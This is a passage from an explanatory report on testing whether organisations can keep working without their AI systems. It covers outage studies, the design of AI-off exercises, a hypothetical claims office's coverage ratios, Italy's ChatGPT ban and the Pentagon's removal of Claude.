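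Larsen, Fong and colleagues, in *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2018), searched 80,381 patient-safety reports and found 76 that described an event linked to downtime. Laboratory orders and results accounted for 37 of these, and medication for 11. In 35 cases staff hadn't followed the downtime procedure or the hospital didn't have one. In 21 cases staff carried out the procedure successfully, but something still went wrong.

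The 76 reports can't provide an error rate, because staff file a report only when they notice a problem and have time to write it up, and they have less time than usual during downtime. But the reports suggest that having a procedure doesn't reliably mean staff will carry it out successfully, since fewer than a third described them doing so.

Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) measured speed more directly in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*. They compared paper records from downtime at two hospitals in the eastern United States with normal operation, and interviewed 17 employees. Laboratory results took 62% longer on average during downtime. The employees confirmed that the delays were serious and often attributed them to mistakes in the procedure and to incomplete or incorrect paperwork.

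The same poor paperwork left gaps in the study's data, so the 62% is approximate. An AI-off exercise could easily have this problem, because the testers may have turned off the software that normally records when each case starts and ends. Someone has to time the work another way. The study also compared days that may have differed in other ways, such as how many patients came in. A planned exercise could avoid this by choosing the day at random.

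The laboratory's instruments and technicians were presumably still there during these outages, so the 62% mostly measures slower communication. It doesn't show how long people would need to make a judgement that an AI used to make, such as interpreting a scan.

### Applying the drills to AI

The nuclear percentages would not reveal the insurance claims office's staff shortage. Of its 140 employees, 90 had assessed claims unaided in the past year. If that counted as taking part in a drill, the office's participation rate would be 64%, which is White on the NRC's scale. If all 140 then took part in an exercise and decided every claim correctly and on time, the office would score 100% on both indicators. Even then, more than half of the urgent claims would be waiting on an average day because the office has too few people.

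The nuclear indicators don't need to measure volume, because the emergency plan only requires a crew to fill a fixed set of posts. Claims, payments and medical scans arrive by the thousand, so anyone running a drill for those services has to measure how many cases people finish as well as the share they get right. The 15-minute rule is still worth copying in principle, because under it a correct answer counts only if it comes in time. A claims office could count a claim as done only if the decision was right and the customer received it before the deadline. Staff would then gain nothing by rushing carelessly or by spending all day on a few claims.

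Outside observers would matter at least as much as in a nuclear plant. An employer that has saved money by cutting staff has a reason to report that the remaining employees could cope, and the team's own manager may have designed the fallback. If the observers withheld their findings, as the NRC does, the test would also show whether the employer can recognise a bad decision without the AI to check it. In some services observers would be hard to find, because they need to know the unaided work and would come from the same shrinking group.

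Graded consequences give an organisation a reason to report a mediocre result. If a bank could lose its licence over a single failed exercise, it would rehearse until nothing could go wrong. Under a scheme like the NRC's, a moderately poor score would lead to another exercise and a closer look at staffing, and the regulator would intervene only after a very poor one. The regulator also needs enough inspectors to follow up, which is harder to guarantee after years of good results.

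These drills also deal with short failures, which limits their use for studying the withdrawal of AI systems. The grid's two hours on a backup, or an afternoon of paper records, would be far too short to reveal the payments office's staff shortage, which appeared only after several days.

The drills also assume a trained workforce. The electricians, pilots and grid operators already know their trades, so a few hours of practice every year or two can refresh their skills at an unusual task. A claims assessor who has only ever approved an AI's recommendations would need months of training first. Without it, the assessor would fail the annual drill every year and learn little from it.

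Finally, everybody in a hospital downtime drill expects the computers to come back. Staff can write brief notes and enter the rest later, and the laboratory can clear delayed samples afterwards. If the system never returned, the hospital would need permanent space for paper files, clerks to find them and a different way of sending results. A drill of a few hours can't easily show whether a delay of 62% would shrink as people got used to the new routine or lead to a queue that grows every day.

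## Running an exercise with the AI switched off

The claims office's coverage ratio of 0.29 assumes that an employee needs 20 minutes to assess a claim without the AI. An AI-off exercise would measure that time instead. The office has to make several decisions before holding one, and most of them trade realism against cost or risk to customers.

### Scope and stop conditions

The office could take the AI away from all 72 practised employees who are at work on an average day. It would then find out whether it has enough supervisors and whether people delay each other. But that would leave only about 40 colleagues to handle the difficult claims that 112 people normally share.

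A smaller test is easier to arrange. Suppose the office picks 18 practised employees at random and has them decide urgent claims unaided for three days, while everyone else carries on as usual. This takes 54 working days of staff time and gives a fair measurement of speed and accuracy. The office then has to assume that each of 72 people would work as fast as the 18 did, which they won't if they all need the same four supervisors. It makes sense to start small and test the whole office later.

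Before the exercise starts, managers write down the conditions for stopping it and name someone on duty who can stop it without asking permission. The claims office might stop if more than one in ten of the decisions it checks would have cost a customer money. A hospital might stop when any urgent scan has waited an hour longer than normal. Tight limits protect the public but can end an exercise before anyone has learned much. If the team hits a limit, managers should report that as a failure to deliver the service safely, not discard the result as a failed test. Technicians also need to rehearse turning the AI back on, because a stop condition is useless if the restart takes six hours.

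### What to switch off

The dependency register provides a first list of systems to turn off. Turning off only the office's main claims model would be a reasonable test of an outage at one supplier, but staff could still paste a garage's invoice into a chatbot and ask whether the price looks normal. To test a withdrawal of all AI, the office also has to turn off the chatbots, the summaries in search results and the tool that transcribes telephone calls. Databases, spreadsheets and programs that follow fixed rules stay on.

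Some AI should probably stay on during the exercise. A firm that turns off the AI that monitors its network for intruders exposes its customers to real attacks. It can leave that system running, record the exemption, and test its security staff separately on recordings of old attacks.

### Discussion, live test or shadow running

In a discussion exercise, or tabletop, the people responsible talk through what they would do. The exercise can be done in a morning, puts no customer at risk, and can cover disasters too large to stage. It is a good way to discover, for example, that three plans rely on the same four employees. Nobody assesses an actual claim, though, so a tabletop can't measure how long that takes.

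Regulators differ in how far they favour live tests. According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, the United States concentrates on tabletops, while UK regulators require simulated attacks on banks' real systems. Testers use those attacks to look for security holes, so they can stop once they have found one. In an AI-off test, people have to do the work for hours or days before the figures are informative, and the public bears the risk throughout. A claimant may be waiting for rent money. A radiologist working without the software may miss a tumour it would have marked, in a patient who never agreed to take part.

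*Shadow running*, in which the AI and the staff work on the same cases separately, removes much of this risk. In the safest version, the AI's decisions take effect and the staff decide copies of the cases without seeing its answers, so customers notice nothing. However, because the staff know their mistakes don't matter, they may work faster or more carelessly than they would if their decisions took effect.

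The office can also act on the staff's decisions while the AI runs out of their sight. A reviewer outside the team compares the two sets of decisions, gets a second opinion on serious disagreements, and releases the AI's decision when the staff are about to miss a deadline. In breast screening, a radiologist could read each image first, and before the patient hears the result, a colleague could recheck any image that only the AI flagged. The exercise would score only the first reading. This version is more realistic, but it protects people only from mistakes that the AI or the reviewer catches. For heart monitoring, where a missed alarm can kill within minutes, simulated patients are a better choice.

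### Notice, length and workload

If staff know the date of the test, they can reread the manual and postpone their holidays. An unannounced test is more like a real failure, but a team with three people off sick could do serious damage. A compromise is to tell staff that the test will happen within the next three months, and give the exact date only to the reviewer and a few managers.

The time at which an exercise starts also matters. In the Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test, the simulated attack came to light outside business hours. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) urged firms to review how the sector would make joint decisions at such times. An AI-off exercise that begins at seven on a Sunday evening would test whether the call-out list works.

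A one- or two-hour exercise shows whether people can find the forms and log in to the old system. A three-day exercise also shows how fast they tire and whether the queue grows, and it involves more than one crew in a workplace with shifts. A two-week exercise would start to reveal the jobs people had postponed. Each extra day costs more and puts more customers at risk, so the claims office settles for three days and keeps records detailed enough to estimate how it would manage for a month.

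The office also has to decide how many claims to send the team. If the 18 staff receive only what they can finish, no queue will form. They are a quarter of the 72 available staff, so their share of the 4,800 daily urgent claims is 1,200. With the AI running in the background, the office can send them all 1,200 and issue the AI's decisions on the claims they don't reach.

The team then has to choose which claims to do first, and firms can get stuck here. In the Bank's 2024 cyber stress test, some participants decided to process no transactions during the disruption, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). Some thought partial processing would make it harder to reconcile their records later. Others believed the rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting some customers ahead of others. The FCA answered that processing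 payments rigidly in order of arrival was more likely to break those rules. The claims office should decide its priorities in advance, for example that a claim from an injured person without income comes before one for a dented car.

The Bank's letter on the 2024 test includes an annex of factors that make a scenario more severe. For an insurer, these might be a hailstorm or a flu outbreak among the staff. A first exercise is easier to interpret with an ordinary workload, because if staff fail on the worst day of the year, nobody can tell whether they have lost skill or the task was impossible.

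### Measurements and observers

The output of the team is only one of the figures that the office needs:

| What observers record | What the office learns from it |
|---|---|
| Minutes from switch-off to the first unaided decision | How long the service stops completely |
| Claims decided correctly and on time | Output for the coverage ratio |
| Hours worked, including overtime | Whether people could keep up the pace |
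| Claims waiting at the end of each day | How fast the backlog grows |
| Routine jobs that nobody did | What would fall due in a longer absence |
| Questions to colleagues and supervisors | Who holds knowledge that others lack |
| Cases the reviewer or the AI took over | How many customers a real failure would have hurt |

To mark the staff's decisions, observers can mix in some past claims with known correct outcomes, and have two experienced assessors review the real claims on which the staff and the AI disagree. Comparing the staff's decisions with the AI's isn't enough, because the AI may be wrong where the two differ.

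As at nuclear plants, the observers should come from outside and hold back their findings until the team has criticised its own performance. Two insurers could exchange observers if they can agree on confidentiality.

### The claims office's result

Over the three days, the 18 employees take 28 minutes a claim instead of 20. At that pace one person does 13.9 claims in 390 working minutes, and 72 people do about 1,003. The coverage ratio falls from 0.29 to 0.21. To reach its minimum, the office would need 345 people at their desks, 98 more than it had calculated.

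Staff got faster each day, which the average doesn't show. Claims took 32 minutes on the first day, 28 on the second and 25 on the third, which corresponds to ratios of 0.18, 0.21 and 0.23. The first day's ratio is the best guide to a one-day outage. The increase by the third day suggests that people recover some of their speed with practice, although tiredness could reverse this in the second week.

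According to the observers' notes, staff spent 20 minutes assessing a typical claim, four collecting documents that the AI used to gather, two waiting for a supervisor and two on the telephone with customers who wanted news. The original estimate of 20 minutes was therefore right for the assessment but omitted the other eight minutes of work and waiting. An ordinary program could collect the documents. If it saved all four minutes, 72 people could do 1,170 claims, a ratio of 0.24. To raise the ratio further, the office would mainly need more people.

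After the repairs, the office should repeat the exercise with different employees and new claims. If the same 18 employees take part, some of any improvement will come from their practice in the first exercise. The office should also keep the first result on record next to the second, because employees would not get to rehearse before a real failure.

### A proposal for 72 hours without AI

A proposal from the AI safety community would require institutions that rely on AI to show, through an exercise of this kind, that they can operate without it for 72 hours, under stress and within agreed error limits. It applies this to chemical plants, where AI typically recommends settings, predicts breakdowns and sorts alarms on top of an ordinary control system. Separate safety equipment shuts a unit down when pressure or temperature gets too high, whatever the AI is doing. The worry is that operators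 will keep this equipment and their override buttons but lose the ability to run the plant by hand.

Under the proposal, any one of three kinds of trigger would move the AI to a purely advisory role or switch it off:

| Trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI health | Failed sensors, unfamiliar data, or settings that swing back and forth after the AI changes them |
| Safety | Readings close to the automatic shutdown limits, or a confirmed leak |
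| Human judgement | Advice that conflicts with what operators see, or suspicion that an intruder has tampered with the AI |

Operators at the console could declare an AI emergency without waiting for a distant team of specialists. The shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stays off and when to shut the unit down. Security staff would investigate but couldn't veto an urgent safety decision.

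The main measurement is the *time to safe manual control*, which runs from the loss of the AI until people have the unit stable within its prescribed limits. The proposal's example target is 30 minutes. Plants would also record error rates without AI and the share of staff who have taken part in AI-off drills. Afterwards, the AI would at first only make recommendations, which people would compare with their own decisions while running the unit.

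In an imagined exercise, a high-pressure distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, has had AI assistance for three years, and managers credit the AI with higher output and fewer near misses. The AI begins to recommend more aggressive settings, the column's readings swing and the alarms conflict. Security staff notice suspicious behaviour in the software that runs the AI. Operators switch off the AI and its alarm sorting but leave the safety equipment armed.

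The participants expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes much longer. Alarms arrive unsorted, newer staff don't know the normal manual settings, and coordination with neighbouring units slows down. One junior operator realises they have seen the column run without the AI only in training slides.

The exercise is hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how long real plant operators would take. It is more useful as a list of things for observers to watch for, such as whether anyone on the shift knows the manual settings.

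The triggers for AI health and safety are practical because instruments can detect them. The human-judgement trigger is weaker because operators who have lost their feel for how the column behaves may no longer notice that the AI's advice is wrong. A 72-hour exercise covers six twelve-hour shifts, so a plant can't pass with only one good crew. Unlike hospitals, chemical plants can shut the unit down if manual control fails, although restarting it has its own dangers.

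### Changing supplier in 38 minutes

Companies can also rehearse a provider switch, which is a far easier test. Synthetic Users, a company whose software simulates people for research interviews, held such an exercise on March 26, 2026. *Business Continuity & Technology Resiliency Exercise 2026* (Ventura, 2026) describes a scenario in which the company's web host and more than half of its requests to OpenAI's models fail at the same time. Engineers changed a setting that redirects requests to Anthropic's models, tested the results and had the AI features working again in 38 minutes, against a target of two hours.

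The engineers actually moved the service rather than just discussing it. They also found faults on the hosting side, including differences between the main and backup systems that they had to fix by hand. But the exercise provides no evidence about residual human capacity, and the company didn't design it to. For example, even if the claims office could replace its model in 38 minutes, its coverage ratio would still be 0.21.

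The exercise also shows why outside observers are useful. Ventura, the company's chief technology officer and head of information security, led the exercise, wrote the report and signed it off. The space for the engineering lead's name still holds a placeholder. Ventura reports that restoring the whole service took 3 hours 50 minutes, just inside the four-hour target. That is exactly the time for moving the web host plus the time for changing the AI supplier, and it leaves out detection and assessment, which took up to 25 minutes. If they came first, as the order of the phases suggests, the total was about 4 hours 15 minutes and the company missed its target. The company met the target if the work overlapped, which an outside observer timing the exercise would have known.

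### Tests of the whole financial sector

The Bank of England has been testing how UK financial firms would collectively cope with failed technology, and its scenarios are getting closer to involving AI. The 2022 test was a voluntary desktop exercise with no pass mark. Firms worked through an attack in which a criminal, helped by an insider, changed payees' details at two firms at once to redirect payments. Breeden and Mackinnon advised firms to consider their fallback systems' capacity and to test whether they could reroute payments quickly and at scale. That resembles a coverage ratio for systems, but a second payment network can have plenty of capacity even when nobody can screen payments by hand.

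*PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (A&O Shearman, 2025) reports that firms that provide or use wholesale services modelled how suspected, confirmed and longer cyberattacks would affect the settlement of transactions. Regulation Tomorrow notes the finding that the employees who first hear of an incident may not know their firm's contingency procedures, which any AI-off exercise could quickly check. In October 2024, the industry and the authorities also simulated an infrastructure failure that forced the whole sector to shut down and restart (Bank of England, 2024).

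In April 2026 the Bank of England launched a stress test of disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties, and it plans to publish the findings in summer 2027. An industry-wide simulation in October 2026 examined the failure of a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The 2027 stress test will include a scenario about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The plans announced for it cover sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption. Financial authorities have also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on coordinating their response to several frontier-AI incidents at once.

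None of these tests, as the Bank and the press describe them, measures work without AI. The cloud scenarios come closest, because any AI running on the failed cloud would stop working. But so would ordinary software on that cloud, AI on other clouds would keep running, and a bank could do well by moving everything to another provider. The 2027 scenario could easily include a measure of work without AI. For example, if a bank had to shut down a compromised fraud model, the Bank could ask how many payments that firm's staff would screen that day.

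The Bank is also studying AI risks to markets. In April 2026 it told Parliament that it was using scenarios and simulations to study these risks, with a focus on "herding", in which many AI agents trade the same way at once (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). It was also considering turmoil caused by AI as the scenario for its next system-wide market exercise, but in October it had not yet decided, according to a person paraphrased in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

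### Exercises in other places

Published accounts of true AI-off exercises are hard to find. In November 2025, nearly 1,000 people took part in Quantum Dawn VIII, an exercise organised by SIFMA, the trade association for US securities firms. They faced a simultaneous hurricane, cut transatlantic cable, market infrastructure failure and cyberattack (SIFMA, 2026). AI came up as a tool for attackers and defenders, but its loss was not among the listed events (SIFMA, *Cybersecurity Exercise*). The US Army's AI tabletop exercise on April 27, 2026, which brought in 14 senior cybersecurity executives, was about using AI in cyber defence (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026).

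An Air National Guard exercise described by Task & Purpose came closer to the idea, because people had to do familiar work in other ways. Runners carried messages, support staff got weather reports by satellite phone, and the exercise reminded pilots that they needed to practise navigating with a clock and a chart. But it tested the loss of communications, so a unit that relied on AI for its planning could still do well.

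The website No AI Fridays encourages software teams to write code without AI assistants one day a week. Its creator claims to have made this compulsory as "CEO of HTMX", which may be a joke, since HTMX is an open-source programming library. The practice might well preserve some skill, but it involves no measurement. It also doesn't remove AI entirely, because the creator is happy for teams to keep using Greptile, an AI code reviewer.

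### How exercises flatter

An exercise can give too favourable a result if managers send volunteers or their best people. To detect this, an auditor can compare the team's scores on the unaided work sample with those of everyone else on the fallback list. If there are no scores, the team members' names may be enough, since a team that has hardly changed in four years is unlikely to have been chosen at random.

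Attendance tends to rise when staff know about the exercise in advance. The claims office normally has 80% of its practised staff at work, so if 95% appear on the day, people have probably moved their holidays. A burst of practice without the AI in the fortnight before is another sign that they knew.

Organisations also prefer to test on quiet days, often for good reason. SIFMA (2025) reported that US securities firms tested their backup sites and recovery plans on Saturday, October 25, 2025, when the stock markets were closed and a mistake could do much less damage. But a quiet day hides a lack of human capacity, because staff face few cases and hardly any telephone calls. The auditor can compare the number of cases, and the share of difficult ones, with those on an ordinary working day.

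Hidden use of AI, such as a chatbot on a personal phone, is harder to detect. Activity counts don't reliably show what people did. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to each send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Monthly counts clustered around 200, and 31% of the queries were repeated or off-task. If the claims office required each employee to process 20 claims a quarter without AI, some might pick the 20 easiest, or ask the AI and record its answers as their own.

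Observers can plant claims on which the AI makes a distinctive mistake. If assessors made that mistake on one in 20 such claims before the AI was introduced, and the team now makes it on 12 in 20, somebody has probably been asking the AI or has picked up its errors from working with it. The test may fail if someone uses a different model that doesn't make the same mistake.

Overtime, a queue that is longer every evening, and neglected tasks are signs that an exercise was too short. Falling output per hour on the last day also suggests that people couldn't have kept up the pace.

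These effects multiply. Suppose the claims office announces the date, and 81 of its 90 practised employees come in instead of 72. The office measures speed using its quickest people, who take 24 minutes a claim, and everyone stays an extra hour. It would calculate about 1,519 claims a day and a coverage ratio of 0.32, about 50% higher than the 0.21 from the random team. An outsider could correct the figure only if the office also published its attendance, working hours and how it chose the team.

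## What real outages and removals of AI have shown

Managers can make an exercise look more successful than it was in ways that are mostly unavailable in a real failure. But real failures happen without observers in place, so anyone studying one has to work out afterwards what people would have done with the AI running and compare that with what they did.

### Turning a loss into a measurement

Take two invented tax offices that each process 1,000 refunds a day, using AI from different suppliers. One supplier's system fails for three days, and the office that relied on it processes only 400 refunds a day. The outage doesn't explain the whole fall of 600, because a public holiday was coming up and the other office, whose AI was working, also slowed down, from 1,000 to 900. Economists correct for this with a method called *difference-in-differences*:

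effect of the loss = change among those who lost the AI − change among those who kept it

For the tax office, that is −600 − (−100), or 500 fewer refunds a day. Without the failure, it would presumably have processed 900 a day, so it lost 56% of its output. The method assumes that the two offices would otherwise have slowed down equally. An analyst can partly check this by seeing whether their output rose and fell together in earlier weeks.

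Economists call an event like this a *natural experiment*, because something unrelated to the two offices determined which of them lost its AI. The cause of an outage isn't always unrelated to the offices it affects. If the supplier's system crashed because its customers were unusually busy, the affected office was already having an unusual week, so comparing it with the other office isn't fair.

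The speed of recovery matters as much as the size of the drop. Suppose the office processed 300 refunds on the first day without the AI, 400 on the second and 500 on the third, while another office processed 400 on each of the three days. Both returned to 1,000 when the software came back. The two offices have the same average during the outage and the same recovery time, but only the first office's staff got better at working without the AI. The analyst should therefore examine the days before the AI's return separately from the days after it.

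It also helps to know what the staff used instead. If half of them opened a competitor's chatbot, the 400 refunds partly reflect a switch between AI providers.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy provided an early natural experiment when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on April 1, 2023. It lifted the ban in late April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones, more than 8,000 in all, using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and where each change is recorded with its time. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

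That figure covers only one narrow outcome, the chance that a user published a release (a finished version of a program for others to download) on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or another organisation, the average chance was 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to nine tenths of that average. These users' total activity didn't change significantly, and neither did two broader measures of their coding. The ban had no clear effect on users who listed no organisation.

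A year later the same two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on over 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison countries. They compared the Monday to Thursday before the ban with the Monday to Thursday after it, and stopped there because the next day was Good Friday. They estimated a separate baseline for each user, to compare people with themselves, and a separate level for each date, to absorb whatever affected all four countries that day.

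This time experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing reported bugs. In the first two business days without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something, and the quality of their work also rose. The effect then shrank.

One possible explanation is that ChatGPT was bad at programming in early 2023. In a study that Kreitmeir and Raschky cite, 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Beginners may have spent longer fixing its code than they would have spent writing their own.

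*Beyond Code* (2025), a later paper on language models in software development, notes that the two economists looked for an effect over only a short period. It adds that they found no significant change overall, but that users closed fewer issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project).

The same researchers, studying the same ban, went from reporting that output halved to reporting that beginners improved. This is a good reason to decide how to measure output before looking at the data. An organisation that studies its own outages will have dozens of figures to choose from, and with that many, at least one will probably have fallen by half.

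The ban also took away very little AI. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, still worked, as did Claude and Google's Bard. Programmers could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides the country a user is in, and searches for these networks rose after the ban. The 2023 paper suggests that the time people spent getting around the block may explain the brief drop in releases.

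ChatGPT was only about four months old at the time, so hardly anyone could have lost a skill by relying on it, and no employer had yet reorganised a department around it. The result is useful as a record of how people reacted in the first week of a partial ban, but not for predicting how programmers would cope today.

### Outages of a few hours

ChatGPT outages provide more natural experiments, and they affect users everywhere at once. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied share trading during these outages. Trading volume fell, especially for companies that had just released news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to digest the news before they traded.

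The study is good evidence that people depended on ChatGPT, in the sense that they behaved differently when it was gone, but weak evidence about whether they could manage without it. An investor who expects ChatGPT back within hours may sensibly wait, even if they could read the company's announcement unaided. To tell whether investors were unable to do the work or just waiting, a researcher would need an outage long enough for waiting to become expensive.

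The same problem affects any essential service with a queue. If a benefits office stops deciding claims for two hours while its AI is down, the staff may be unable to decide them without it, or they may have chosen to wait until it is back. A manager could tell which by looking at the urgent claims. If staff decided those on time and left the others, they were probably choosing to wait. If the urgent claims were late too, the staff probably couldn't decide them without the AI.

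*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable! (2026)* is a diary study of how knowledge workers experienced going without language models. Diaries can record things that activity logs miss, such as a task someone quietly dropped or a colleague they asked for help for the first time in months. But diaries don't measure output against a comparison group, and people who agree to keep one about losing their AI may not be typical users.

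Published studies that measure output during outages of coding assistants are surprisingly hard to find. Such outages are well suited to study because almost everything programmers do is timestamped, and when one supplier has an outage, the customers of other suppliers can serve as a comparison group. A researcher would need to know which assistant each programmer used, which employers could supply. The researcher should also count errors in the code for some weeks afterwards, because programmers who lose their assistant might keep up their pace by skipping tests.

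### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Unlike outages, which end by themselves, the removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from the US Department of Defense was deliberate and took more than seven months.

The department's dependence was fairly new. According to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it would work with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis software company, to bring Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a defence contract worth $200 million.

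Pentagon staff mostly used Claude to make large amounts of text and data readable, and it was not connected to weapons. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting alone.

Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reports that on February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for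 firms linked to foreign adversaries.

Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth set the six months as the time for Anthropic to hand over its services to another provider. The plan from the first day was to change suppliers, and whether staff could do the work without AI never came up. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the department had to make the change during a war.

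#### Delay, and some work in Excel

In March, staff and contractors told reporters they were reluctant to give Claude up. According to Air Force Times, some staff were deliberately slow to stop using it because they were still building automated workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. People who expect the AI to come back behave much as they do in an outage, so the removal is a less reliable guide to how they would act if they knew it was permanent.

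Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. His estimate was for security approval, not for how long users would need to manage without Claude. Another contractor thought recertification would take months.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. Changing everything around the model took longer. Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. The department also ordered contractors to find out how far they relied on Anthropic's products and report back. In effect, they were compiling a dependency register under a deadline, and it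 would have been better to start one earlier.

Kahn pointed to another problem that a count of migrated systems would leave out. People who have used one model for months know which of its answers need checking. After switching from Claude, they may keep looking for its mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

An official told Air Force Times that staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, where they had previously asked Claude. This is the only indication in the episode of what staff could still do without AI, and it includes no numbers. The department could have measured this for the one task by recording how many searches an analyst finished in a day with each method and how many of the results were right.

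#### A missed target

Claude was still in use when the deadline passed at the end of August. The legal position was also unclear. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes news reports that a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful on August 27. But a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25 (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026).

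Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reported on August 31, in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that staff could now use replacement models from xAI and OpenAI, as well as Google's, on the department's own AI portal. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90% complete and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

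On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. This was 220 days after the order to stop and five weeks after the target date. Genbeta, citing the BBC's report, writes that nobody has explained the delay. The South Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", but Genbeta reported that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after the deadline. Former officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, said the department was using Claude for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran until late September. Both accounts could be partly true if one part of Maven moved early and another late. Michael's 90% is also hard to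 interpret because he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, and the remaining 10% may have included the work that was hardest to move.

#### What 220 days measures

The work went to other AI models, so the 220 days measure a switch between providers. The government overran its own six-month deadline even though it had full legal authority over its staff and a strong political wish to be rid of one supplier.

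Withdrawing AI altogether might formally have taken less than 220 days, because much of the delay came from approving and connecting new models, which an analyst who goes back to Excel doesn't need. The work would then have slowed down, by an unknown amount.

Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department needed several. Having several is sensible protection against another dispute with a supplier. But some offices became more dependent on AI while they were removing Claude. One official told Vincent that their team had been ordered not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. If such orders were common, the department's remaining capacity to work without AI probably fell during the removal, even though the removal eventually succeeded.

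Another official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The government systems also had AI, but it couldn't run agents or read the official's email. The estimate therefore compares good access to AI with poor access, so it doesn't show how much work would be lost without AI. It is also only one person's impression.

### A firm that removed its accounting software

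The best-documented case of people having to take over from a tool is still the IT services firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied. When the firm no longer had its fixed-assets software, its accountants turned out to have lost the skills the software had replaced.

In a hypothetical example of this skill, a firm buys a server for €12,000 and spreads the cost over four years, or €250 a month. After 30 months, when the accounts value the server at €4,500, the firm sells it for €3,000 and has to record a loss of €1,500. The arithmetic is easy, but the accountant also has to know that the sale requires an entry, when to stop the monthly charge, and how to account for replacing half the server's parts in the second year. People who rely on software to handle this for years have no reason to remember how to do it, and the monthly totals still look right even if they forget.

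*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, by some of the same researchers, explains why nobody notices the loss of skill. The more people rely on the software, the more complacent they and their managers become. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, maintaining their own competence and checking the results. As their skills decline, they rely on the software even more.

Researchers can't get a coverage ratio from a case study like this. It explains how the loss happened in one organisation, mainly through the accounts of people who worked there, and gives no figure for lost output that could be applied elsewhere. It is useful for comparison with Italy. The accountants had relied on their software for years, whereas the Italian programmers had used ChatGPT for a few months at most and recovered within days, if they lost anything. The two cases differ in many other ways, but they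 fit the idea that the damage depends on how long people have gone without practice. An organisation that came through an early outage well therefore shouldn't assume that it would do so again five years later.

Evidence about what happens after an AI system is removed is scarce. *AI Debris* looks at a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it marked down women's applications. Journalists reported why Amazon abandoned it, but no independent account shows how recruiters worked afterwards. The paper also discusses the Dutch tax authority's algorithm for spotting fraud in childcare benefits, which contributed to false accusations against about 26,000 families. A parliamentary inquiry examined that affair in detail, but the paper's evidence covers the harm to families, the cabinet's resignation and the slow compensation, not how well officials assessed applications once the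 algorithm was gone.

*AI Debris* also describes how withdrawals are harder to measure because an AI system's old risk scores and categories often stay in the organisation's records, where staff may go on using them. Suppose a benefits office removes its fraud model but keeps the scores. In the first month, staff can still see a score for nearly every claimant, and their decisions may look as good as before. A year later, many claimants are new and the old scores are out of date. The first month's results would therefore overstate how well staff work without the model. The office could avoid this by separately measuring how staff perform on cases the model never scored.

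### The fire in Daejeon

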